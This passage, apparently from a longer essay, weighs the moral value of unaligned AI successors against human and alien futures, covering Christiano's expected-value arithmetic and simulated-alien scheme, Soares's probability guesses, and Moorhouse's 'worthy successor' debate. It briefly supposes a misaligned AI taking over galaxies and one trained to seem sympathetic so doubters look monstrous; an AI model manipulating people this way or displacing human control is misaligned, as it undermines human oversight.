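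If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worth 0.9, and a good successor has to be worth more than that to be the better choice. If other civilizations would recover 84 per cent of our resources and use them as well as we would, extinction is worth 0.84 and the gamble is worth 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.84) = 0.984. A successor that takes those resources from them therefore has to be nearly as good as an aligned AI.

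Christiano thinks people should treat a conscious machine well, but that its being a moral patient doesn't mean they should be happy with whatever it does to a billion galaxies. He thinks comparing AI systems to corporations is just as accurate as the common comparison to children, whose strange tastes their parents learn to accept. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading across the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Developers could also train such a system to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster.

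He also rejects the opposite view, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He finds the golden rule compelling, even towards beings who can offer nothing in return, and thinks it plausibly covers aliens. To show how an unaligned successor might deserve the same treatment, he describes a plan that he admits is implausible and insane. Humans would simulate an Earth-like planet until evolution produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. Humans would then show its members the real world and hand it over to them.

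If every civilization did this, they would in effect swap planets, and Christiano thinks that would be much better for everyone than a 10 per cent risk of extinction. But a selfish civilization would keep its own planet and might also receive someone else's. He would therefore test the simulated aliens and release only those who would have made the same offer in our position. If one civilization in ten passed, the search would take about ten times as many resources. We also have a selfish reason to take part, because we might be in a simulation ourselves, being tested by someone outside it.

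Critics doubted that we could run the test. To learn whether the aliens would hand over their world, we would have to predict what they would do after simulating aliens of their own, who would face the same choice. Christiano thinks we could judge by watching many smaller decisions. A bigger problem is that the test measures willingness to cooperate, so the child-eating aliens might pass it. They could honourably give up their planet in return for another, and then eat their children there. Rerunning evolution might also create immense numbers of suffering animals before intelligent life appears.

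Christiano roughly guessed that the value of unaligned AI in its own right might make up for 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it. He thought further work could reduce the figure to nothing or raise it above 90 per cent. He would still prefer an aligned AI to a successor that was probably good, because people could then keep thinking before making an irreversible choice.

In a response to Christiano, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people expect little moral value from unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximizer. The evidence includes its author's Twitter poll. The poll may show where this opinion came from, but the opinion could still be correct. It would be more useful to know which preferences AI training tends to produce.

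### Soares on aliens and machines

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a less hopeful ranking in 2022. He thinks humanity with a friendly superintelligence would produce the best future, followed by humans who never built one, a randomly chosen alien species, and finally a misaligned AI. He expects a large drop in value at each step. Some of his guesses follow, and he calls all of them rough and unstable.

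| Question | Soares's guess |
|---|---|
| How many technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI? | One in three |
| Are many advanced alien species sentient? | Odds of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 in favour, if his theory of consciousness has no huge mistakes |
| Does that theory have a huge mistake? | About a 25% chance |
| Would fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligent AIs be conscious? | A 90% chance |
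| Would aliens produce a future about as bad as physically possible? | Less than a 0.5% chance |

Soares thinks human consciousness is a fairly accidental product of our evolution, so a species could build starships without being conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober would ask what important difference separates those aliens from us. Soares has only part of an answer, and he warns that we readily see minds where there are none, even in stick figures. But our tendency to see minds in drawings is weak evidence about whether beings that argue and build cities are conscious.

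He still expects most aliens to be more like "brethren" than paperclip maximizers. He would welcome meeting them, even though humans would then control fewer galaxies. He would even be fond of hypothetical ant-like aliens that would happily lay eggs in our corpses and refrain only because we are well defended. But if humans had three times as many stars as the ants, he would not give them a third of ours to make the shares equal, because he thinks the ants would probably do less good with the stars.

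On Soares's ranking, *r* may be very small. If aliens would produce a hundredth as much value as humans would, our extinction would reduce the future's value by 0.99*V*, and it would hardly matter whether the universe was crowded. But *V* is an average over possible human futures, and Soares is pessimistic about AI. Suppose humans have a 5 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise build a machine that makes everything worthless. Then *V* is 5. Aliens who would produce a future worth 1 have an *r* of 0.2, and those who would produce one worth 10 have an *r* of 2. Someone who expects humans to fail therefore has less reason to prefer humanity to an average alien species, even if humanity at its best would be far better. Soares nevertheless advises against destroying ourselves in the hope that aliens take our place.

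### Keeping the future human or finding a worthy successor

Fin Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who want it to be radically different. He calls the first view "humanity forever". Its supporters fear that a future run by artificial successors might contain nothing we now care about, even if the successors reflected carefully and did nothing that offended anyone. Moorhouse cites Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" as an example of the second view, which holds that the best futures have different values and perhaps different kinds of inhabitants.

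Both sides want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AI, so they can support many of the same precautions. They would disagree once the danger had passed. If a safe and thoughtful machine civilization offered to take over every galaxy beyond our own, people who want the future to stay human would see accepting as giving away nearly everything, however well the machines behaved. The other side might see refusing as a waste. Moorhouse thinks the two sides might be able to trade and compromise.

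Neither view alone determines how bad human extinction would be. Loyalty to humanity can give people a reason to want our species to survive even if aliens would do just as well. Someone who hopes for a worthy successor might want humans to survive because she thinks they are more likely to produce one than an average alien species is, but she could also think they are less likely. Before counting aliens as replacements, she would need to know whether they met the same standard of worthiness she applied to machines.

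Soares looks forward to strange new minds and does not want to preserve present human opinions, but he denies that we should be indifferent about which minds replace us. He thinks any standard for choosing among them has to come from the values humans would hold after reflection. Someone who believes in moral truths that any species could discover would reject that claim, but could still agree with him that being alien or more intelligent does not make a successor worthy.
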